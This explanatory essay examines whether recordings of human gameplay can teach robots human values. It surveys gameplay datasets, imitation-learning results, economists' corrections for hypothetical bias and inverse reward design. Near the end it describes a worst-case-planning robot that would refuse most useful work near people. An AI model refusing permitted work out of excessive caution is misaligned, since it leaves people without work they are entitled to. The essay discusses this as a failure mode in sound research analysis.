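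Being able to restart a game can make players look less cautious than they are and encourage them to act out of curiosity. Suppose a player would spare a character 95 times in 100 but replays the chapter to see the other ending. The recording then contains one killing and one sparing. Under the noisy-choice model, this record would imply that the player is indifferent between the two. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. The sightseers in the *World of Warcraft* outbreak behaved as one would expect of people who can come back from the dead, but there was no comparison outbreak in which death was permanent.

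Points also create motives, and the evidence for this is better. *ArcheAge* players worked for levels until the levels were about to be erased, so most of that effort reflected the game's rewards rather than a general love of work. Free points can also distort generosity, if people treat them like the experimenter's five euros. But points don't override everything else, since the score did not explain who fought and who fled in *Bleeding Edge*.

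Anonymity might make a player's own concern for others easier to see, because it removes the wish to look good, but it could also weaken that concern by hiding the person who would normally arouse it. The donation experiments suggest that anonymity matters less than one would think. Players who handed coins to a collector gave €1.21 on average, compared with €1.34 for those who gave through a computer, and meeting the collector raised the correlation with later donations by only 0.07, which could be chance. However, Wang and Navarro-Martinez added the collector last, after players had already earned their money, and she might have made more difference to people giving away a windfall.

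## Datasets of human gameplay and the models trained on them

Companies already train robots on recordings of people playing games, mostly to teach the robots skills. These datasets contain far more play than any experiment on players' motives, but they seldom include why players did what they did. Most consist of video frames and button presses, and some add the instructions the player was following.

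### Minecraft, a playhouse and a request for data

Most gameplay videos online don't show which buttons the player pressed. In 2022, OpenAI worked around this with Video PreTraining (VPT), a method that trained a model to play the building game *Minecraft*. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software logged their keys and mouse movements. OpenAI used these logs to train an inverse dynamics model, a program that infers which keys the player pressed from the frames before and after an action. It infers only the key press, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reason for it. The program labelled 70,000 hours of online videos, and a second model learned to imitate the labelled play.

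OpenAI then improved the imitator with reinforcement learning. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao et al., 2024) points out that the rewards at this stage were hard-coded to raise performance on particular tasks. OpenAI did not base them on anyone's preferences or try to infer them from the players.

Developers can now get this kind of skill without copying players' key presses. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that four agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model finished *Minecraft* in just over a day of cooperative play, for about $520. The agents wrote 2,783 JavaScript programs along the way. The researchers gave them the goal of defeating the dragon.

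Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) describes a virtual playhouse that recorded instructions as well as actions. Hundreds of participants moved around a simulated house, chatted, and asked each other or an agent to do things such as build a tower of blocks. The project collected more than 25 years of interaction. Agents first learned to imitate the participants. Participants then watched agents at work and marked moments of clear progress or clear error. A reward model learned to predict these marks, and the agents practised using its predictions as rewards. The imitating agent succeeded at building towers 28% of the time. Its success rate rose to 57% after one round of feedback and 72% after two, compared with 61% for people.

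The playhouse agents learned something about what people wanted, but from people's judgments of the agents rather than from how people played. Those judgments concerned the instruction, so they could teach an agent that "close to the box" means beside it, but little about what people care about when nobody has asked for anything.

In *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, for recordings of at least a thousand people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple situations. He hoped to use them to deduce human preferences. The suggestions included *Minecraft* recordings, chess, online poker, auctions and dating sites.

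Charlie Steiner replied that he found it "a little dull" to treat a game's score as a stand-in for human value. He proposed games with aesthetic choices, such as building a house in *The Sims*, though he worried that they might involve too little planning. Another reader said he had entered a 2018 contest about building a dataset of human values and won by arguing that the approach wouldn't work.

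Steiner's idea partly avoids the problem of imaginary stakes. A player who gives a virtual house large windows sees those windows, so the choice may be decent evidence of taste. It's worse evidence of how much the player would pay for real windows, and no evidence of how the player treats bystanders.

### What the current datasets contain

Medal, a service for saving and sharing gameplay clips, has the largest collection. Its sister company General Intuition trains models on the clips. General Intuition was valued at $2.3 billion after raising $320 million in June, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026). By late September it had raised another $220 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion, according to Takahashi's *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (2026). Players are on course to upload three billion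 clips a year to Medal. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) lists robotics and self-driving cars as the intended uses.

Accounts differ on what the labels contain. The Robot Report writes that they record exactly which button a player pressed and when. Medal tells its users that the labels are descriptions such as "Player moved forward" and "Goal was scored", not raw key presses. (It also says that anyone can opt out and have their past data removed.) Under either account, the labels record what happened in the game but not the player's reasons, such as why the player at the square hit someone.

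General Intuition builds action models, which select actions, and world models, which predict what will happen next. One of its world models, MIRA, generates a playable version of the car football game *Rocket League*. According to i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act*, MIRA learned from 10,000 hours of matches between bots. A world model can therefore learn how cars bounce and balls roll without any human players.

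*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), by NVIDIA and its university partners, uses public videos in which the player displays a picture of the gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of this footage and trained a program to read the gamepad, which it did correctly in 96% of frames. After filtering, they had 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games, and they trained a model to imitate the play. The model produces the next 16 actions from a single frame. Adding past frames didn't improve it, so the finished version has no memory of earlier frames. An agent like that couldn't return a favour the way the players in the cooking game did.

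Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built on the company's Gemini language model. It learns from human demonstrations with language labels, some of them written by Gemini, and can then practise in new games by itself, with Gemini setting the tasks and scoring the attempts. The labels make these recordings more informative than button presses alone, but a label such as "cut down the tree" describes a task, and players can follow the same instruction for very different reasons.

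| Dataset | Size | Recorded besides the picture | Who played |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 hours | Keys and mouse, inferred by a program | People who posted *Minecraft* videos |
| Playhouse | More than 25 years of interaction | Actions, instructions and chat | Hundreds of participants |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours | Gamepad buttons and sticks, read off the screen | 818 video creators, before filtering |
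| D2E | 335 hours, plus 1,055 labelled by a program | Keys and mouse | 14 annotators, plus people who posted on YouTube |
| Medal | Billions of clips | Actions and events | People who saved their own clips |

### From a clip to a robot arm

*D2E*, short for "Desktop to Embodied AI" (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), investigates whether gameplay on a desktop computer can prepare a model to control a robot.

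Fourteen annotators played 31 games, including *Minecraft*, *Stardew Valley* and *Grand Theft Auto V*, while a program saved the screen up to 60 times a second and timestamped every key press and mouse movement. This produced 335 hours of play in a month. A robot dataset of similar size took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect.

The recordings were then used to train an inverse dynamics model like OpenAI's, but for many games at once. Its most important setting was how much of the video after a given moment it could use to identify the keys pressed at that moment. This matters because the scene starts to move only a moment after a player presses the key for "forward". In games like those it had trained on, the model identified 39% of key presses without any later video and 73% with an extra tenth of a second. The training cost about $800 in computing time.

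This model predicted what players had pressed in 1,055 hours of YouTube videos from 20 games. Many of those labels must be wrong, because on a game absent from its training data, *Ogu and the Secret Forest*, it got only 28% of key presses right, though a specialist model got 12%.

Choi and colleagues next trained a policy, a billion-parameter model that learned to produce the players' actions from what was on the screen. One version used only 259 hours of the annotators' play, and another added the YouTube videos.

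In the last stage, the policy controlled a robot arm. The arm doesn't use a game's keyboard controls, so people demonstrated the new task on the arm itself, picking up a blue cube and placing it in a white box, 208 times. The policy continued training on these demonstrations, and the arm then attempted the task 30 times. It succeeded in 80% of attempts after either kind of game training and in 70% without any.

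### How much carried over

That real-world result was 24 successes instead of 21, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence from simulated robots is stronger. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the annotators' recordings raised the success rate from 84.8% to 96.6%. Most of the gain came from the longest tasks, where the rate rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. Adding the YouTube videos lowered the overall rate to 92.2%. Choi and colleagues attribute this drop to the precision that handling objects requires.

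In simulated navigation the pattern was reversed. The success rate was 75.3% with the annotators' recordings alone, and adding the YouTube videos raised it to 83.3%. The improvement was largest when the instructions were misleading. On a simulated pavement, for example, success with such instructions rose from 40% to 73%.

In a newer project, *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a different robot model on 223 hours of the D2E recordings to predict both the player's next keys and the next second of video. They then fine-tuned it on LIBERO and compared it with the same model without the game stage. The game stage raised successes from 1,718 to 1,811 out of 2,000 attempts. Of the 40 tasks, 24 improved, ten got worse and six stayed the same. Successes at putting two mugs on their plates rose from 14 to 30 out of 50, while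 successes at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24 out of 50.

Shan and colleagues are cautious about what caused the gain, because the version with game data also received 12,400 more rounds of training, which could account for some of it whatever the data. They also ran each version only once per group of tasks, so a second run might have given different results.

NitroGen tested transfer only between games. When Magne and colleagues left one game out of the training data and then fine-tuned the model on that game, it completed about 10% more tasks on average than a model trained from scratch. With only 30 hours of data from the new game, the advantage reached 52% for some kinds of task.

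General Intuition hopes to reduce the need for real-world data by far more than this. According to Silicon Canals, the company argues that robot makers could otherwise have to record a million hours or more, and that a model with a basic grasp of space and time can spare them most of that work. The humanoid result in *From Gameplay to Policy*, which used a handful of demonstrations per task, fits that argument. It is plausible that gameplay can teach a model to interpret video, navigate and time its movements, and that a modest amount of robot data then adapts these skills to a particular body.

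These tests counted cubes in boxes, destinations reached and levels completed, but none measured a motive. A robot that reaches its destination without bumping into anyone may still treat people no differently from furniture. To find out, researchers would have to check whether it gives people more room than furniture, or slows down near them even when that makes the trip longer. The D2E recordings include *Grand Theft Auto V*, a game in which players can drive over pedestrians, and the success rates don't show whether the robot learned any of that behavior.

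### What players post and what engineers discard

Even counting how often players hit bystanders would be difficult with these datasets, because the footage isn't a fair sample of play. People use Medal to save the moments they want to show their friends. PodRocket's *World Models & General Intuition* describes the company's material as highlights and "peak human gameplay", which is probably an advantage for learning skill.

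Clips that players choose to save can be badly misleading for learning motives. Suppose a player crosses a square 1,000 times and hits a bystander on 100 of those crossings. The player saves a fifth of the collisions, because they look spectacular, and 1% of the uneventful crossings. A model trained on the resulting 20 collisions and nine uneventful crossings would be learning from data in which 69% of crossings end in a collision, when the true figure was 10%. An engineer who knew both saving rates could correct for this, but nobody records the crossings that players don't save.

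Medal also plans to save clips automatically, using a model trained on the moments people save now. If this works, Medal will collect more of the same kind of footage, including from players who would never have posted it.

Other datasets are biased in other ways. The videos behind NitroGen average almost two hours, so they aren't highlights. But on-screen gamepads first became popular among speedrunners, who compete to finish a game fastest, and a speedrunner is the sort of player who would cut across the square. Magne and colleagues looked for a mix of casual and expert players to offset this. Even so, someone who displays a gamepad for an audience is presumably trying to impress or entertain it.

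The filtering also removes inaction, some of which may be caution. Magne and colleagues found that a model trained on all the footage did nothing too often, so they kept only segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, which left 55% of the footage. Shan and colleagues likewise dropped samples in which the player touched neither keyboard nor mouse for a second, about 6% of the total. Both decisions make sense for training a capable player, but such filters treat a player who sees a bystander, lets go of the controls and waits for them to pass the same as one who has walked away from the game. They would keep braking done by holding a button, but would often remove caution shown by waiting.

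Players also lose almost nothing when they fail. Some of the tasks in NitroGen's tests can take people several hours of repeated attempts, and few would keep trying if each failure broke a real machine. Pim de Witte, General Intuition's chief executive, argues that seeing many crashes helps the company's models handle events that are hard to predict. Takahashi quotes him as saying that the company sees more accidents in simulation on any given day than happen "across the entire USA".

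He has a point, at least about world models. Real crashes are rare and terrible to collect, and a model that has seen thousands of simulated ones may be better at predicting where a skidding car will end up, provided the game's physics are realistic. But the same clips can be bad data for an action model. If it copies the driver who caused the crash, it learns the driving that led there, from someone who had no real car to lose and could injure nobody.

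D2E's recordings avoid some of these problems because the annotators played for a dataset, not an audience. But the annotators presumably knew that a machine would learn from their play, and Treiman and colleagues found that this knowledge can change how people play. Like other players, the annotators also faced no real harm if they crashed in a game.

### Three jump pads

A model that imitates a biased sample will reproduce the bias, because of how imitation learning scores its guesses. In the usual method, the model assigns a probability to each action the player might take, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the player really took. If players hit the bystander in a share *p* of encounters and the model predicts a hit with probability *q*, its average penalty is

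−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The average penalty is smallest when the model's rate of hitting the bystander, *q*, equals the players' rate, *p*. If players hit the bystander 73% of the time, a model that does the same has an average penalty of 0.58, while a model that hits the bystander 1% of the time has a penalty of 3.36. Training therefore moves a careful model towards the players' habits, and would do so even if the players were careless only because nothing was at stake.

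Jelley and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a harmless choice in *Bleeding Edge*, the team game in which Sharma and colleagues had compared players who fight with players who flee. At the start of a match, players run across an island to one of three jump pads, which throw them onto different parts of the main map. The best pad depends partly on where the opponents are. The researchers trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary matches and then ran it from the starting area 1,000 times.

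The agent reached a pad in 56% of runs. It used all three and favoured the middle one, as the players had. Further training on 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, raised the success rate to 89% and made the agent's choices more even, matching the new recordings. The agent had learned how often players chose each pad, but not necessarily why they chose it.

Jelley and colleagues had to train their agent further to make it always take the left pad. They had it make a set of runs, which a short script, rather than a person, compared in pairs. The script ranked runs that reached the left pad above runs that reached another pad, and ranked runs that reached no pad last. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and the agent then trained for 9,600 runs, about a day of play, using the model's scores as rewards. By the end, the agent consistently went left.

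About 100 comparisons were enough for the reward model to agree with the script more than 90% of the time. It learned best when it started from the agent's way of processing the picture rather than a random one. Imitation had evidently taught the agent to recognise things that matter for judging a run, but not which runs to prefer.

The right pad proved harder, and after a day of practice the agent reached it in only about 40% of runs. The selected recordings had left the agent rarely going to the right pad from starting points on the right-hand side, which accounted for only 1% of its runs that ended at that pad. Half of all runs began on that side, and in those the agent rarely earned a reward. The researchers solved this by adding a stage in which the agent first imitated the fifth of its own runs that the reward model scored highest.

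### Skill first, values later

Jelley and colleagues compare their method to how companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to imitate text from the internet, including the toxic parts, and later training on human preferences makes it helpful. They expect an agent that imitates play to pick up the conduct of novices and malicious players in the same way, and they see this as a reason for the later training stages, not for avoiding gameplay. Silicon Canals reports that General Intuition's chief executive similarly compares robotics today to language research before GPT-3, with each company gathering its own data for its own machine. He thinks one general model could make most of that work redundant.

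On this view, it hardly matters that players run people over, because the recordings only teach an agent how to perceive and act. People set its goals separately, as the researchers did when they told the *Minecraft* agents to kill the dragon. The jump-pad result supports this up to a point, since a preference that would have taken less than an hour to label by hand redirected an agent trained on more than a year of recorded play.

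The other side can cite the right pad. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that an agent already shows occasionally, but it does little for behavior the agent never shows. If players stop for the bystander in one encounter out of 1,000, an agent that copies them would stop about ten times in 9,600 runs, at least until reinforcement learning began to change its behavior. The extra stage that fixed the right pad case would have very few good runs to choose from. If a filter has already removed the players who waited, the agent may never stop, and someone would have to demonstrate stopping.

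A preference for one pad is also much simpler than care for bystanders. A script can check which pad an agent reached, and a run takes about ten seconds, but care for bystanders has to apply in situations that nobody thought to include in the comparisons. Jelley and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of the agent's network, to preserve what it had learned from play. That protects its skills, but it would also protect unwanted habits in situations the new rewards don't cover.

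This matters for robots to the extent that their behaviour still comes from play. In D2E, 208 demonstrations showed the arm exactly what to do with the cube, and Shan and colleagues' robot learned its movements from robot data, with game commands serving only as practice, so neither machine had much opportunity to act like a gamer. A robot tuned on only a few minutes of real data would have seen very few encounters with people. If someone stepped in front of it in a way those minutes didn't cover, its reaction would have to come mostly from the games. Gameplay attracts investors because it saves so much real-world data, but the less real-world data a robot is trained on, the more the habits of play can influence its behaviour.

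## Ways to correct for low stakes

Nobody can raise the stakes of a game that people have already played. But economists have long tried to get realistic answers from people who have nothing to lose, and some of their methods might help with gameplay. Machine-learning researchers have worked on building machines that rely less on a reward function that may be wrong.

In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani and colleagues list 56 tests of the economists' methods in surveys where people choose between described options. The methods reduced the bias in 36 tests, gave mixed results in 14 and failed in six. But about half the tests had no real choices to compare with. In those tests, the researchers assumed that people overstate what they would pay and counted a lower figure as a success.

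Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, compared imaginary prices with real ones. The average ratio of imaginary to real prices was 1.42 in studies that used some correction and 2.52 in studies that didn't. The studies covered different goods, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

### Asking people to choose as if it were real

The most common correction is cheap talk, a script that people read before they answer. It warns them that respondents often promise more than they would really pay, and asks them to answer as if the money were real. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) found that cheap talk significantly reduces the bias. Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018) reports that it closed 41% of the gap between imaginary and real spending. *Cheap talk efficacy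 under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019), an analysis of 67 studies, found that it lowers stated values by about 20%. The two figures are consistent, because if people say they would pay twice what they really pay, a 20% cut brings the ratio down to 1.6, which closes 40% of the gap.

Individual tests are less consistent. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) examined 12 articles that tested cheap talk and printed the script. Three found it effective, four had mixed results and five found it ineffective, though two of those five found no bias to correct.

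Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, tested a cheap talk script on choices about life and death. They asked 651 people in the Netherlands to choose between policies that would raise health insurance premiums to make more donor organs usable. Without the script, people would pay €3.72 more a month for every 100 deaths prevented. The script lowered this by €0.93, or by €1.33 when a follow-up question made people think about the script. Nobody had to pay, so the experiment can't show whether the lower figures are closer to what people would actually pay.

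Cheap talk also corrects in the wrong direction for the player at the square, who probably looks more callous in the game than he is. A script for him would have to warn that people drive more carelessly in games and ask him to drive as he would on a road. He would then be acting out a prediction of his own behaviour, and such predictions can be inaccurate, as they were when people only read about the electric shocks.

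Another method is to have people swear to answer truthfully. *Discrete Choice under Oaths* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a task where the researchers had assigned a value to each option, so there was a correct choice. People chose correctly no more than 56% of the time for imaginary money and 60% for real money. Signing an oath removed nearly half of the errors. In the noisy-choice model, this looks like an increase in *b*, which measures how consistently people choose. It doesn't show that an oath makes an imaginary victim matter more. When people chose according to their own preferences, oaths clearly worked in only two of the five tests that Haghani and colleagues list. It is also unclear what a player would swear to, because a player who runs over a drawing in a game isn't lying.

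Certainty scales have the best results. After answering, people rate how sure they are, and researchers can count an unsure "yes" as a "no". This closed 99% of the gap between hypothetical and real answers in Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis. *The Efficacy of Seven Hypothetical Bias Mitigation Methods* (Penn, Jiang and Hu, 2025) compared seven methods against a group that had real incentives, and only the certainty question eliminated the gap. Cheap talk and oaths had little success.

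Researchers still have to decide how sure people must be of their answers, and a bad rule can make the bias worse. In one study of flood protection, correcting for uncertainty raised the estimate of what people would pay, even though researchers already expect people to overstate such amounts.

Cheap talk, oaths and certainty questions all require the player's cooperation. In a recording, the nearest substitute is hesitation. Some researchers have tried to infer uncertainty from response times and eye movements, so an engineer could give less weight to collisions that followed a long pause. But the player may have paused to work out the steering, and only a comparison with real choices could show how much to reduce the weight.

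### Making the choice count

Researchers can also tell people that their answers will have consequences, which closed 95% of the gap in Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis. People have to believe it, though. In a study of tree planting that Haghani and colleagues describe, answers matched real payments only among people who thought they had more than a weak chance of influencing the policy. The kind of consequence matters too. In a study of renewable energy, people who believed their answers would affect policy were willing to pay more, while those who believed they would have to pay were willing to pay less.

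A studio could truthfully tell players that their driving will train a robot that works among people. That would give their play a consequence, but the ultimatum game experiments suggest that players who know this may behave differently than they would if they were acting for themselves.

The most direct remedy is to make the stakes real. Fitzgerald argues that experimenters should keep doing so, either for every choice or with some probability. A common way to save money is to carry out only one randomly drawn decision. This works well when the draw applies to both sides of a trade, as when people either get a yoghurt and pay for it or do neither.

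In a driving game, a random draw for payment would reduce the victim's expected loss but not the player's gain, because the player saves ten real seconds with every collision while the victim loses money only if the draw picks that encounter. If it picks one encounter in 100, destroying a $1 bonus costs the victim one cent on average, and the player has little reason to brake. The studio would have to make every collision cost the victim money, or put $100 at stake in the encounter it draws.

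### Fitting one model to play and to real choices

Joint estimation is the economists' method best suited to existing recordings. It fits one model to imaginary and real choices together. Researchers typically assume that people make the same trade-offs in both but may choose more consistently in one than in the other. Including imaginary choices can add situations that rarely occur, and the real choices keep the estimates realistic.

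Joint estimation worked in all 11 tests that Haghani and colleagues list, but partly because researchers usually judged the combined model against real choices after fitting it to data that included real choices. Chiu and Guevara (2019) put a related method to a harder test, building imaginary choices around commuters' actual trips. Its estimates of what people would pay to save time were statistically indistinguishable from estimates based on real trips, and it was better than an ordinary survey at predicting real trips that the researchers had set aside.

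Joint estimation doesn't require the players' help, but it does require choices with real stakes that involve the same trade-off, made by the same players or similar people. A small paid experiment could supply these choices for the player at the square. Suppose each bystander now represents a different participant, who loses a $1 bonus if the player hits that bystander. Suppose also that the player, who hit the bystander in 73% of unpaid trials, now does so in 12%.

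The odds of a hit are 12 to 88, and their natural logarithm is about −2. With *b* = 2 and *g* = 1, as before, 2(1 − *w*) = −2, so *w* = 2. The player would give up 20 seconds to save a stranger's dollar. In the unpaid game, *sw* was 0.5. If a collision there stood for the same loss, then *s* = 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the player gave the loss a quarter of the weight it had when a dollar was at stake.

This result depends on *b* being the same in both versions. If real stakes doubled *b* to 4, *w* would be 1.5 and *s* would be 1/3. The engineer can check this by varying the time saved in each version and estimating *b* separately for each.

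The assumption that the unpaid collision stood for a lost dollar is more doubtful, because the screen showed a person being run over. If the player thought of it as an injury with a weight of 200, *s* was only 0.0025. Dividing 0.5 by 0.25 gives 2 whatever the collision represented, because the engineer calculated the 0.25 from the dollar's weight of 2. The paid experiment therefore links the unpaid game to a real loss of one dollar, but it doesn't show how the player values a life.

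### From a dollar to a life

To extrapolate from the loss of a dollar to the loss of a life, the engineer has to assume how concern grows with harm. One simple assumption is *w* = 2*H*ᵃ, where *w* is the level of concern, *H* is the size of the harm in dollars, and *a* determines how fast concern grows. For illustration, a death could count as a harm of $10 million.

| *a* | Weight on a death | Delay the player would accept to prevent it |
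|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 seconds |
| 0.25 | about 112 | 19 minutes |
| 0.5 | about 6,300 | 18 hours |
| 1 | 20 million | 6 years |

Every row fits the paid experiment equally well, because *H* = 1 for a one-dollar loss and *w* is then 2 whatever *a* is.

Larger bonuses would help the engineer estimate *a*. If *a* is 0.5, a $10 bonus has a weight of 6.3, and the player would almost never destroy it to save ten seconds. The engineer would have to offer a saving of about a minute to see the player sometimes destroy the bonus and sometimes spare it. Even with $100 bonuses, the engineer would have to extrapolate to a harm 100,000 times larger. An error of 0.1 in *a* would change the estimated weight on a death by a factor of five.

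Some people refuse to treat a death as a very large financial loss, so concern may not follow a smooth curve. Smeele and colleagues allowed for this by adding a separate penalty for saving money at the expense of patients' lives or health. Without the cheap-talk script, the average penalty was close to zero, but religious people would pay €6.69 a month more than non-religious people to avoid such trade-offs. An engineer who fitted one curve to everyone would miss that difference.

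Ethics also limits how far the engineer can raise the stakes. People can agree in advance to risk losing a bonus, and perhaps getting a brief shock, but the engineer can't risk anyone's life in a staged demonstration, even though the engineer most needs an answer for situations where people could die.

Ordinary driving partly avoids the problem of low stakes, because drivers already take small risks with other people's lives. Suppose a driver is indifferent between losing ten seconds and adding a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian. The driver then gives a death one million times the weight of a ten-second delay. Researchers could infer this from journeys people would make anyway, without adding any danger. But if the driver thought the risk was one in 100 million, the death would have 100 million times the weight. Researchers therefore still need to know what the driver believed,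 as they do with players of the game.

### Treating the game's reward as evidence about the game

An engineer who can't determine a weight can at least build a machine that treats it as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows one way to do this. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She doesn't mention lava because there is none where she tests the robot, so a robot that follows the function literally may later drive into lava.

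Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, interpreted in light of the environment she had in mind. It assumes she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour in that environment that is better by her true standards. Formally, the probability that she writes a given function is proportional to the exponential of β times the true value of the behaviour it produces, where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Her test environment has no lava, so the function she wrote is not evidence about how bad lava is.

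The robot therefore keeps many candidate reward functions and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small simulated maps. The training map had only dirt and grass besides the target, while about 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used the method were much better at avoiding lava than robots that took the written reward literally.

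The method was designed for rewards that people write, but the same reasoning applies to rewards inferred from play. Suppose an engineer gives a 95% probability to *w* = 0.5, the weight inferred by taking the game literally, and 5% to *w* = 10. Cutting across the square gains 0.5 units in the first case and loses 9 in the second. The average is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.025, so a machine that maximises the average reward would run the person over, while one that plans for the worst case would drive round.

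This protection can fail if the machine can't distinguish real people from drawn ones. In a harder test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground instead of a lava detector. The robot still avoided lava when the reward depended directly on those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target. A vision system that labels drawn and real pedestrians alike as "person" could cause the same problem, because the game would appear to have covered real people. Engineers may want such a system anyway, since shared labels help skills transfer from the game.

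Planning for the worst case can also make a machine useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Suppose a delivery robot can save ten seconds by taking a route that adds a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone. The expected loss is 0.06 units if a death has a weight of 6,300, which makes the route worth taking, but 200 units if the weight is 20 million. A robot that considers both weights possible and plans for the worst case would refuse this route, and probably most other useful work near people.

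Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If every candidate reward assigns zero to the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay where it is, which can be dangerous, for example in the middle of a road. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other options, such as avoiding places where the candidate rewards differ widely.

Finally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that designers' errors are independent and left systematic errors to future work. Players who are careless because nobody gets hurt all err in the same direction, so a machine that ignored this would assign a higher probability to the wrong weight as it received more recordings.

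### Asking and correcting in real settings

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions. These questions are most useful when the answers would distinguish between the candidate rewards. Villin and colleagues similarly request demonstrations where they would be most informative. People can also correct a robot while it works.

Corrections in a real yard have an advantage over gameplay because the supervisor knows the workers are real. Suppose the engineer considers weights of 0.5, 2 and 10 equally likely, and a supervisor can stop the robot before it reaches anyone. In the noisy-choice model with *b* = 2, the supervisor would stop a ten-second shortcut 27% of the time if their weight were 0.5, 88% of the time if it were 2, and almost always if it were 10. After three stops in a row, the probability that the weight is 0.5 falls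 from 33% to about 1%. Weights of 2 and 10 are both still plausible, at about 40% and 59%.

A shortcut that saves 50 seconds would distinguish a supervisor with a weight of 2, who would nearly always allow it, from one with a weight of 10, who would nearly always stop it. But if the supervisor allowed it, the robot would hurt someone, so safe corrections can show that a weight is high but not how high. To find out, the engineer would have to ask the supervisor what the robot should do, and the supervisor would again be making a choice about imaginary harm.

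A robot given an instruction such as "never hit anyone to save time" doesn't need an exact weight at the square. The instruction helps less when every route carries a small risk, because the choice of route then depends on how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.
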